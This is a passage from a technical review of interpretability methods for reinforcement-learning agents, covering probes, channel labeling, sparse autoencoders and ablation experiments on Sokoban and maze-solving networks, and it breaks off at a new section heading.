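Widening the probe's input from one square to nine raises the baseline score by about 0.25 but the cell-state scores by only 0.01 to 0.08. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the information about a square at that square's own position. This is broadly right, but the neighboring squares also hold some of the information. For boxes in layer 1, including them cuts the gap to a perfect score by about half, from 0.13 to 0.06. This would be expected if the directions form connected paths, because the direction at one square then helps determine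 the direction at the next.

Other probes tested what the network stores. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict only whether the agent would use a square again, and not the direction, scores rose only mildly. If the network only marked the squares it would use, probes should have scored much higher on this easier question than on directions. They also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole cell state. These probes had 10,240 weights but beat the raw-observation baseline only slightly. Bush and colleagues take this to refute the idea that the agent stores an ordered list of moves, but it only counts against a list that a linear probe can extract. The network seems to store something more like a map with arrows that show where boxes will go, but often not which box goes first.

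Taufeeque and colleagues found that, on hard levels, the corresponding box probe on the 10×10 network predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### How the decoded plan changes from tick to tick

Applying a probe at every tick can track the plan over time. Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 episodes and decoded both concepts after each tick. The probes' macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers.

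This score measures agreement with what the agent later does, though Bush and colleagues treat it as the quality of the plan. The agent starts to act from the state at tick 15, so that state should predict its actions better than the state at tick 1, even if the final plan is no better than the first. Bush and colleagues also fitted the probe to third-tick activations, so it may decode the first two ticks of a step incorrectly if the network's activations differ systematically between ticks. Comparing only the third ticks (3, 6, 9, 12 and 15) avoids that problem.

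A set of handmade levels gives stronger evidence. Each has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another box beside a target at the entrance. Pushing the near box straight onto the near target blocks the corridor and loses the level. If the network works backward from the far end, a longer corridor should take more ticks. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the 14-square levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded path first runs straight into the near box, while another stretch of path grows back from the far end. When that stretch reaches the entrance, the first part changes so that the agent pushes the near box out of the way. The agent fails these levels without thinking steps and solves them with five.

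In other handmade levels, decoded box routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. When two routes lead to the same target, one switches to a different target. Routes appear even on boards with no agent, although on some of these the whole plan later vanishes. When Bush and colleagues put a wall across a decoded route, the route moved. When they opened a shortcut by removing a wall, the route changed in three of the five examples they show. They designed the levels for clear pictures and present a handful of cases for each pattern, so these examples establish that the patterns occur but not how often. The arrows show that a route changed but not why, so they don't establish Bush and colleagues' description of the agent as realizing that a route is blocked and evaluating alternatives. Explaining the change requires examining the weights.

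Taufeeque and colleagues used their box probe to test whether cycles give the 10×10 agent more time to compute. If they do, the decoded plan should be worse than usual when a cycle begins and should improve faster during it. Plans improve as a level proceeds anyway, so they compared each step in a cycle with a step at the same point of another episode. F1 was 51.1 out of 100 at the start of cycles and 68.1 at the matched steps. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles, against 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, against 1.37. The two distributions overlap, so some cycles may be accidents. The F1 scores of 51.1 and 68.1 are well below the probe's overall 86.4, probably in part because most cycles begin within the first five steps of a level, which Taufeeque and colleagues had left out of the training data.

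Measuring how plans develop over training is harder because the labels change with the agent's behavior. Bush and colleagues had to collect new episodes and fit new probes for each of 50 checkpoints, one per million training steps. The probes' scores rose together with the number of extra medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. This correlation is weaker support than it looks, since most abilities improve during early training and so correlate with one another.

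### Controls for the probe itself

Training the same linear probe on the raw observation shows whether the answer can already be decoded from the input. Other controls address other trivial reasons a probe might succeed.

One control is to fit the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Even an untrained DRC(3,3) network carries information across the whole board within one step, so a probe on a single square of the cell state has indirect access to the entire level, which the single-square baseline lacks. This wider view could explain some of the difference between the baseline's 0.25 and the probe's 0.93, though probably not most of it, because random weights would have to trace routes around walls by luck. Comparing the trained and untrained networks' scores would measure what training contributed.

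A control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 for probes on language models, tests how well a probe can memorize. The analyst trains the probe on arbitrary labels instead of real ones. For Sokoban, one could assign each 3×3 pattern of symbols one of the five classes at random and keep that label wherever the pattern occurs. Training gave the network no reason to represent such labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorizing patterns. If the labels were redrawn each time a pattern occurred, no probe could predict them, and every probe would look good by comparison. The difference between the real score and the control score is called selectivity. A probe that scores 0.93 on pushes and 0.30 on the arbitrary labels is picking up something in the network, whereas one that scores 0.93 and 0.85 may just be good at memorizing.

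A probe with 160 weights is too small to memorize 6.8 million labeled squares. But it can still rely on something that merely correlates with the concept, and the correlation may hold only in the data that the analyst collected.

### Data from other policies

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests how much the source of the data matters, using model-free recurrent agents on tasks whose hidden state is known exactly. In one task, an episode spells out a binary number digit by digit. At each step the agent chooses the next digit with probability one half, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end if the number is divisible by 5. To play well, it has to keep track of r, the remainder when the number so far is divided by 5, which it never sees directly. Each new digit b changes r to the remainder of 2r + b.

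Allchin fits a linear probe for this hidden state, splits the data by episode, and reports

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority),

where "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If that is 0.30 and the probe's accuracy is 0.65, recovery is 0.5.

Recovery on the divisible-by-5 task was 0.48 on data from the agent's own play, but fell to 0.26 when Allchin probed the same frozen networks on random digits. An agent that has learned anything steers toward favorable states, so in its own games the hidden state correlates with recent digits and the agent's choices. A probe can use these correlations even if the network hasn't tracked the remainder properly. Subtracting the majority accuracy corrects for one state being common, but not for these correlations.

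The effect was smaller over a wider range of tasks. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata, which are machines that move between a few states as they read symbols, and used five training seeds for each. Average recovery was below 0.5 for 106 automata with data from the agents' own play and for 112 with data from random play. Ten automata had passed only because the agents' own behavior inflated the probe's score, and four passed only with random play. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the difference came mainly from how often states occurred and what they occurred with. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear one moved only three automata across the 0.5 threshold, so the choice of data mattered more here than the choice of probe.

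Allchin also trained networks of the same design directly to identify the hidden state, and they did so almost perfectly. The architecture could therefore hold the state, and the low recovery was due to what the agents had learned from reward.

A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of language models, shows why the untrained baseline matters. On a divisible-by-7 task with only eight symbols, a probe predicted the remainder with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 0.87 before any reinforcement learning, compared with 0.14 for chance. A researcher who probed only the trained agent and compared the result with chance would have credited reinforcement learning with an ability the model already had.

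Random play can't be used in the same way for Sokoban plans, because the labels describe what this agent will do. An analyst could instead let another policy make the first few moves, hand control to the agent, and label the remaining steps from its behavior. The labels would still describe what the agent will do, but the positions would include some that it doesn't normally reach.

### Decodable information may not be used

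Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its agents are model-based, unlike the maze and Sokoban agents. A learned model predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and a separate planning procedure picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The researchers trained versions of the model with different additional objectives and tested them on an object-pushing task. The probe scores below are R², the share of the variation in a property that the probe predicts.

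| Additional training objectives | State | Action | Action toward goal | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| Predict the action between two states | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| Four objectives, including rough reward and value estimates | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
| Predict the action between two states and toward the goal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |

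No probe score varies by more than 0.03 across the models, while success varies by 43 points. A probe can pick out the few directions that encode an object's position and ignore the rest, but the planner compares outcomes by straight-line distance in activation space, which includes every direction. Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the planner's ordering of action sequences and the real ordering. It was 0.28 for the model with no additional objectives and 0.41 to 0.42 for the others. This difference can't fully explain the spread in success, since the models with 64.0% and 92.7% success had almost the same correlation. Wang and colleagues also trained each version only once, for a single pass through the data, so part of the spread may be due to chance. With ten passes, the gap between the best version and the model with no additional objectives shrank to 2.7 points.

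The later layers of a model-free policy also apply fixed weights to the activations, and those weights may not respond to the direction a probe has found. In one task Allchin studied, the agent has to make a sequence end in 1000. A probe's accuracy was 0.62 above the majority baseline, yet the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate. On a similar task with the ending 101, Allchin edited the activations along the direction the probe had found. Across five training seeds, the action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases. In two of the seeds, the edit did no better than one in a random direction, so although the state was decodable on this task, there was no sign that the policy in those two networks used the probe's direction.

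In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found another mismatch besides the one between their box and agent probes. They also trained a probe to predict the next box, which had an F1 score of 74.2. When they edited the hidden state to change this probe's prediction, the agent's actions followed the new prediction in only 5.5% of cases on average, compared with 49.3% for box directions. The crudeness of the edit may again be part of the reason.

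A layer with a higher probe score can also be a worse place to intervene. Bush and colleagues trained another Sokoban agent, with nine layers and one tick per move. Its box plans were slightly easier to decode from layer 8 than from layer 6, but steering boxes with the probe's vectors worked much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan but only layer 6 alters it.

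## Reading individual channels and learned features

A probe combines all the channels at a square, so a high score doesn't show which channels the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that earlier probes on Sokoban networks gave weight both to channels that drive the agent's behavior and to channels that only correlate with them. Researchers can instead examine the channels one at a time. Each channel can be viewed as a picture of the board, and the Sokoban network's 96 channels, or the 128 in the middle of the maze network, are few enough to look through by hand.

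Single channels are more likely to be meaningful in some parts of a network than in others. In a ConvLSTM, the gates apply multiplications and nonlinearities to each channel separately. Mixing two channels would change the result, so it matters which channel holds which information. The encoder for the Sokoban observation consists of two convolutions with no nonlinearity. Any invertible linear mix of its output channels would leave the network's behavior unchanged if the next weights were adjusted to undo it, so an individual encoder channel need not mean anything.

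### From a picture to a label

The basic experiment is to change one thing in the input and see which channels' activations change. Mini and colleagues kept a maze fixed, put the cheese in different places and plotted the activations each time. In channel 55, the positive activations moved with the cheese. They found the eleven cheese-tracking channels by looking at plots like these.

Moving only the cheese is important because the cheese was always in the top-right region during training, so a channel that responds to that corner would look like a cheese channel on any training maze. Positions in the maze match positions in the channel only approximately. Cheese at row 10, column 20 of a 25×25 maze should appear around row 6.4, column 12.8 of the 16×16 channel, which falls between positions.

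Since Mini and colleagues judged the plots by eye, the number eleven depends on how clear a pattern they required. A channel that responds weakly, or only when the cheese is close to the agent, would be easy to miss. This may be one reason real cheese attracts the agent more reliably than edits to the eleven channels do. It would help to score all 128 channels numerically, including those that looked blank. The analyst could subtract the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, find where each channel changes most, and count how often that position is next to the cheese over several hundred new mazes.

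Even a perfect score would not establish what the label means. Channel 55 might represent where the cheese is or a place to go, and because these are often the same place in these mazes, only an intervention can show which one it represents.

Changing only one thing is harder in Sokoban, where moving a wall may reroute the agent's whole plan and alter dozens of channels. It is more useful to compare a plan channel with what the agent does next, which requires the same labels from later behavior that a probe needs.

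### Shifted and inverted channels

A channel can store information a square or two away from the square it describes. This doesn't harm the network's computation, because a later kernel can shift everything back. To measure these offsets, Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a regression to each channel 25 times, moving the board features by −2 to 2 squares vertically and horizontally, and kept the shift with the lowest error. They found that 71 of the 96 channels are offset by at least one square, nearly always up, left or both.

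An uncorrected shift can produce a wrong label. If a channel is active at the square just above a box that the agent is about to push up, an analyst could describe it as "a box will leave this square upward", shifted by one square, or as "a box will arrive at this square from below", with no shift. Both descriptions fit equally well, so for shifts along the direction of movement the choice is partly a convention. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they checked all 96 shifts by eye and found them accurate. However, their channel notes disagree with the regression for several channels that track box pushes. For some, the notes give a shift of one square left and the regression gives one square up, and for others the reverse is true.

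The sign of an activation also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues name channels by layer and number, counting from zero, so L1H17 is channel 17 in the hidden state of the second layer. This channel has strongly negative activations where the agent will push a box down. L0H10 is negative where the agent will walk down and positive where it will walk up. Someone looking only for positive activations would miss what L1H17 represents and would label L0H10 as representing only walking up.

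### The Sokoban labels

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation at a square stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | the agent's immediate next move |
| Entity | 8 | a target, or in some channels a box or the agent |
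| No label | 21 | no pattern that the researchers could see |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Four of the next-action channels, one per direction, mark the agent's next move at its square. The other four spread this move over the whole board, and the final dense layer computes the action from them.

The combined group is the most loosely defined. For two of its channels, L1H2 and L1H23, the researchers note only box pushes to the left. They call L2H25 unclear, except for one square that seems to follow either the value estimate or the time elapsed. So the researchers don't understand all 75 labelled channels equally well.

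### Near and distant moves

If the network had only one channel per direction, it would have trouble with squares that boxes cross twice. In the earlier example, the agent pushes one box up from a square at move 10 and another box left from the same square at move 25. The "up" and "left" channels would both be active at that square, without indicating which push comes first.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network has separate channels for moves within roughly the next 10 steps (short-term) and moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead (long-term). Seven of the 20 box channels and one of the ten agent channels are long-term. In the example, a short-term "up" channel represents the first push and a long-term "left" channel represents the second. Once the first push is over, the short-term "left" channel becomes active and the long-term one fades. The researchers saw the same pattern when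 they averaged over many such crossings, except that the long-term "up" channel does not fade. The probes in the previous section could not have revealed the second push, because their labels record only the next push off each square.

The researchers measured how far ahead each kind of channel predicts using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen square where the move will happen has a higher activation than a randomly chosen square where it won't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The short-term channels have a high AUC for moves up to 10 steps away, and the long-term channels for moves from 10 steps away to the end of the episode. The next-action channels have an AUC close to 1, but only for the next move.

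AUC can overstate how well a channel picks out the correct squares when those squares are rare. If a box will be pushed left from only one of 64 squares, an AUC of 0.95 means that on average about three of the other 63 squares have a higher activation than the correct one. A high AUC therefore supports a channel's label, but it does not guarantee that one can read the plan off the channel square by square.

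### Checking the labels with a regression

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the concepts in their labels account for the activations. They described each square with 17 yes-or-no features. Five describe the present board: agent, floor, box on a target, box off a target, and empty target. The other twelve describe the future: box movement, agent movement, and next action, each in four directions. They then used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from these features. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual activations, with next-action channels counted under "agent".

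| Group | All 17 features | Present board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent movement and next action | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Entity | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| No label | 40.2% | 15.5% |

For box channels, adding the future features triples the correlation, which is strong evidence that these channels concern future moves. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the present board alone gave correlations below 20% for all channels, but their averages contradict this for three of the five groups. The high figure for entity channels is not a problem, since targets are visible on the board.

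A correlation of 66.4% corresponds to only about 44% of the variation in a channel's activations. The researchers regard the correlations as lower bounds because a yes-or-no record of the agent's actual moves cannot capture how activations build up gradually or sometimes represent routes the agent later abandons. This is plausible, but the correlations could also be low because the labels miss part of what the channels represent.

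In the bottom row, future moves raise the correlation for the unlabeled channels by about 25 percentage points, as much as for the combined channels. Some of the unlabeled channels therefore seem to carry information about the plan in a form that is hard to see. The researchers' notes also suggest this, with entries such as "very very faint horizontal moves" for L0H12.

A low correlation doesn't prove a label wrong, either. L2H28, labeled "next action: up", has a correlation of only 15.4%, lower than most unlabeled channels. Yet when the researchers edited the next-action channels, the agent's move changed as intended almost every time. Timing may partly explain the low correlation, since these channels become strongly active at the second of the three ticks and a reading taken at another tick could miss this. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the other three next-action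 channels have correlations of about 45%.

### Why there are so many copies

The Sokoban network has three to six box channels for each direction, and the maze network has at least eleven channels for one piece of cheese. Taufeeque and colleagues say the copies help in Sokoban by separating near moves from distant ones and by speeding up planning, since each layer that holds a copy of the path can extend it in turn. On a 20×20 level, the plan had reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick. By then, a path confined to one layer could have grown by only about four squares beyond what the encoder fills in directly.

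Neither reason explains every copy. L0H9 and L0H17 are in the same layer and both represent short-term pushes to the right, one with negative activations and the other with positive ones. Training doesn't penalize spare channels, so some of the redundancy may have no function. Either way, copies weaken any test that removes channels one at a time.

### A network whose channels did not specialize

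A policy network trained on Heist, another maze game, does not have a channel for each thing that matters. In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys (always in the order blue, green, red), opens the matching locks, and then reaches a gem. The network's architecture is similar to the cheese network's but smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen.

To look for something like a "blue key channel", researchers put the agent in a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step of a single run, they recorded the activations for four versions of the observation that differed only in that object, which was one of three keys or a gem. In the third and fourth layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels. The activations for different objects rose and fell together over the run, with average correlations of 0.96 in the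 third layer and 0.93 in the fourth.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the four observations share the same walls and agent position, so most channels would rise and fall together anyway. The consistent differences in level are more informative, since they suggest that the network distinguishes the objects by how strongly a channel responds.

The first layer did have specialized channels. Five identified the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. Deeper in the network, activations seem to combine an object's identity with progress through the level. They are strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit and move toward zero as it collects objects. In one fourth-layer channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. A snapshot from the start of a level would suggest a label such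 as "unvisited corridor", and seeing the change requires a recording of the whole episode.

Success with individual channels on one agent doesn't guarantee success on the next. The number of goals may explain why dedicated channels were found in one network and not the other, but the two networks also differ in depth and training, and most of the Heist results come from a single checkpoint.

### Features spread over several channels

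When a probe can decode a property but no individual channel has a clear interpretation, the network may store the property as a pattern across channels. For example, high activation in two channels might mean "enemy", while high activation in the first and low activation in the second might mean "coin".

Matrix factorization finds such combinations without being told what to look for. The analyst arranges the activations in a table A, with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

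A ≈ W × F

Each row of F is a feature, a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. Non-negative matrix factorization allows no negative numbers in F or W, so features can only add to one another, which usually makes them easier to recognize. The analyst has to choose the number of features. The method also needs non-negative activations, so each channel of a Sokoban network would first have to be split into its positive and negative parts.

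Jacob Hilton and colleagues applied this method to an agent that plays CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), combining it with attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributes to an output such as the value estimate. The simplest version multiplies the activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. If an activation is 2 and each additional unit lowers the value estimate by 1.5, its attribution is −3. Because that rate may depend on the activation, Hilton and colleagues averaged it while scaling the activations from zero to their actual values.

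The resulting features corresponded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and the attributions showed which of them raised or lowered the agent's estimate of how well it would do. When the researchers edited the weights to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard, it failed far more often because of that hazard. They also found that features were easier to interpret in agents trained on more varied levels, so an agent with varied training is a better choice for analysis when one is available.

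### Sparse autoencoders

Factorization usually compresses many channels into a few features. A sparse autoencoder goes the other way and looks for more features than there are channels, on the assumption that only a few are active at a time. It is a small network trained to reproduce the activations x of the network under study:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of z. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero. Each remaining entry is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec gives its direction in activation space. In a convolutional network, the autoencoder can process the channels at one position at a time, so its features keep the layout of the board.

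Autoencoders can find features that are missed when inspecting individual neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the early layers of an image-recognition network where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at various angles. The autoencoders found curve detectors that filled gaps in this set, and split some neurons with several meanings into simpler features.

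Autoencoders did not have this effect on the Heist network. Researchers trained them on the third and fourth layers, with four times as many features as channels. The reconstructions preserved practically all of the agent's performance. But, like the original channels, a single feature could redirect the agent toward different objects depending on its strength. The researchers took this as confirmation that the mixed encoding is real and not an artifact of looking at single channels.

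That interpretation is reasonable, but if the network does encode identity by strength, the test was almost certain to give this result. An autoencoder represents a stronger activation in the same direction as a larger value of the same feature, so it doesn't need a separate feature for each object. Most of the successful edits also required values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so they show how the later layers respond to extreme values, which may differ from how the network uses those features in ordinary play.

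Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable case in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their agent is a small transformer that sorts objects into four buckets. It was trained first on example moves and then by reinforcement learning. One of two hidden rules determines which shape belongs in which bucket, and the agent has to infer the rule from which moves the game accepts. One autoencoder feature is active when the agent opens an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move succeeds about half the time, as expected for a first guess between two rules.

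To score the autoencoder, Tan and colleagues collected the features that were at least 80% precise for a concept, meaning that the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. They then asked how often at least one of these features was active when the concept was present:

| Concepts | Share of cases found | Precision of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen object | 78.5% | 72.2% |
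| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51.3% |

The second column shows why the perfect score for buckets means less than it seems to. Features can share correct detections but make different mistakes. If two features both fire on the same 80 correct decisions and each also fires on 20 different wrong ones, each is 80% precise but the pair is only 67% precise. With thousands of features to choose from, a group can cover every case while producing many false alarms. Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action from its features. Because the bucket is part of the action, recovering buckets was nearly guaranteed, so the result for shapes is more informative.

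### Plausible pictures and unreliable scores

It is easy to read an explanation of an agent's behavior into the images that all of these methods produce. Akanksha Atrey and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. They found that published papers often used saliency maps to explain an agent's behavior without testing the explanation. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a bright patch around a gap in the wall of bricks suggests that the agent has learned to aim for the gap. If so, the patch should follow the gap when the bricks move sideways, but it didn't do so consistently when the researchers shifted them. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

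The same criticism applies to a heat map of channel 55 or of an autoencoder feature. Moving the cheese partly answers it, because this tests a prediction that could have failed. The labels for the Sokoban channels answer it where they predict moves on levels that the researchers did not use to come up with the labels.

Numerical scores for autoencoders can also mislead. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of quality measures for autoencoders on language models. In one test, Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and built a perfect one from the true features. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, which measures whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier. Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, had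 practically no correlation with how well the autoencoders had recovered the true features. At some settings, scores on both measures got worse the longer an autoencoder trained.

The most reliable measure was the accuracy of a probe limited to a few features, but on the artificial data such scores were near their maximum for nearly all the autoencoders, good and mediocre. Chanin also cites two findings that cast doubt on labeling features by hand. Anton Korznikov and colleagues found that random features match trained autoencoders on several common measures. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start reproduces only about 30% of its features.

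Chanin's audit covers language models. Board games offer a better check because an analyst can compare autoencoder features with the agent's future moves, using random directions and the original channels as baselines. If the features predict moves no better than single channels do, the extra work of using an autoencoder has not helped explain the agent.

### Are single neurons good enough?

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because they thought neurons in language models were polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) weakened that view when they found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject.

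On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a broader argument in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. One of its examples is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, long a standard illustration of arbitrary mixing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes Cammarata's new interpretation, in which the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Each neuron has two "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones.

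The progress is real but easy to exaggerate. In 2023 Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The new figure for GPT-2 XL is about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error on that figure is about four percentage points either way, so the larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that knowing a neuron's main function guarantees a complete picture, since the neuron might do something else in combination with others.

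*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published on Anthropic's research site, also identifies polysemantic neurons as one of two main obstacles to reading a network's weights directly, because each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. This is closer to Cammarata's position than it sounds, since a neuron with one main function can still serve others in some contexts.

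The evidence for reading single neurons comes from language and image models, so it doesn't establish that the channels of a policy network are interpretable. But it supports the maze and Sokoban researchers' approach of reading single channels first, then using factorization or autoencoders for what remains. Cammarata's separation of positive and negative activations is also worth trying on the Sokoban network. Its channel L1H4 is positive where a box will go left and negative where a box will go right. Taufeeque and colleagues count it among the combined channels, but each sign has a single, simple meaning.

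## Ablating and swapping activations

A channel can match its label on thousands of boards without affecting what the agent does. To test whether a network uses a channel, researchers overwrite the channel's activations during a run and check whether the agent's behavior changes. The result depends a good deal on the replacement values.

### Four replacements

Let a(x) stand for a channel's activations on an input x. The usual interventions replace a(x) as follows:

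| Intervention | Replacement for a(x) | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | whether behavior depends on the channel's output at all |
| Mean ablation | (1/N) × Σ a(xᵢ), the average over N ordinary inputs | whether behavior depends on how the channel varies between inputs |
| Resampling | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random, often from inputs that share a property with x | whether the channel affects behavior through anything besides the shared property |
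| Activation patching | a(x*), with x* chosen to differ from x in one respect | whether the channel passes that difference on to the output |

These interventions can give different results for the same channel. Suppose later layers multiply an activation by 2 and add the result to the score for "up". The activation is 5 on the current input x, 4 on average and 5 on the partner input x*. Zeroing it lowers the score by 10, mean ablation lowers the score by 2, and patching changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives the general rule for this linear case. With a weight β, patching changes the output by β(a(x*) − a(x)), whereas zeroing changes it by −βa(x). An essential channel with the same activation on both inputs will therefore look irrelevant under patching. Zeroing can make a channel look important even if it carries no information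 about the board, because removing a constant that later layers rely on can break the network.

### Activations that never occur in normal play

Setting an activation to zero often does something other than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They work with language models and take pairs of inputs that call for opposite answers. Let m be the midpoint between an activation's values on the two inputs, and Δ its value on the opposite input minus its value on the present one. A replacement value v then has the dose

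λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose (λ) of 1 leaves the activation at its normal value, 0 sets it to the uninformative midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value for the opposite input. If the activation is 4 on the present input and 6 on the opposite one, the midpoint is 5. Zero is on the same side of the midpoint as 4 but five times as far away, so zeroing the activation gives λ = 5. This makes the signal five times as strong, when the analyst meant to remove it. Some channels in the last convolutional layer of the maze network never come near zero, including one that ranges from about 20 to 55.

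Mean ablation keeps each activation within its usual range, but the resulting grid may be unlike any the network has computed before. For example, a cheese-tracking channel averaged over many mazes would be slightly active in many places but strongly active in none.

Resampling and patching insert activations that the network computed, but they mix activations from two inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such mixing will eventually produce unnatural states in almost any network. In their simplest case, the normal values of two activations fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the center. In the maze network, the other cheese-seeking mechanisms still respond to the real cheese after the eleven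 cheese-tracking channels are swapped, so the later layers may receive signs of cheese in two places.

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural state harmless when later weights cancel out the deviation. They call it pernicious when the deviation activates pathways that stay dormant on normal inputs, because the agent may then behave as predicted for the wrong reason.

One check is to measure how far the edited activations lie from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analyzing reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance

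D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. It flags anything above 2 by default. That threshold would be much too low for the 32 channels at one square of a Sokoban layer, because the average of D² over normal activations equals the number of channels, which puts a typical D at about 5.7. It would be better to set the threshold from the distances of activations recorded in ordinary play.

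Using inputs that differ in only one respect also helps, because it keeps the inserted activations close to the originals. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted activations. Such input pairs are harder to build for a network with memory, since the donor run needs a suitable history as well as a suitable board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) avoided this difficulty by using a version of the Leela Chess Zero policy network that sees only the current position. An analyst of the Sokoban network can't do the same without removing the plan under study.

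### Swapping the cheese channels

The maze test described earlier is a resampling experiment. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the eleven cheese-tracking channels with activations from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

Mini and colleagues take the 11% as a sign that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position. But some of it could come from mazes in which the agent is almost equally likely to make either of two moves, so that any small disturbance changes which one it picks. Swapping eleven random channels in the same mazes would show how often that happens.

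Mini and colleagues did run this control in a smaller test on 30 mazes, with a different measure. There they averaged the change in the action probabilities over every open square:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese changes the effect of swapping the cheese-tracking channels but makes little difference to the effect of swapping others, which supports their label. However, 70% of the effect of swapping the cheese-tracking channels remains when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they expected, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the policy. Large influence alone can't explain the remaining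 effect, because a channel that depended only on the position of the cheese would have the same activations in both mazes, and swapping it would change nothing. The eleven channels must therefore carry something else that affects the policy.

The 40% figure may understate how well the channels convey the cheese's position. When Mini and colleagues inserted activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually headed for the top-right corner, much as it often ignores real cheese far from the top-right corner. A swap can therefore transfer the cheese's position perfectly without making the agent go to it.

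### Tracing the maze agent's wrong turns

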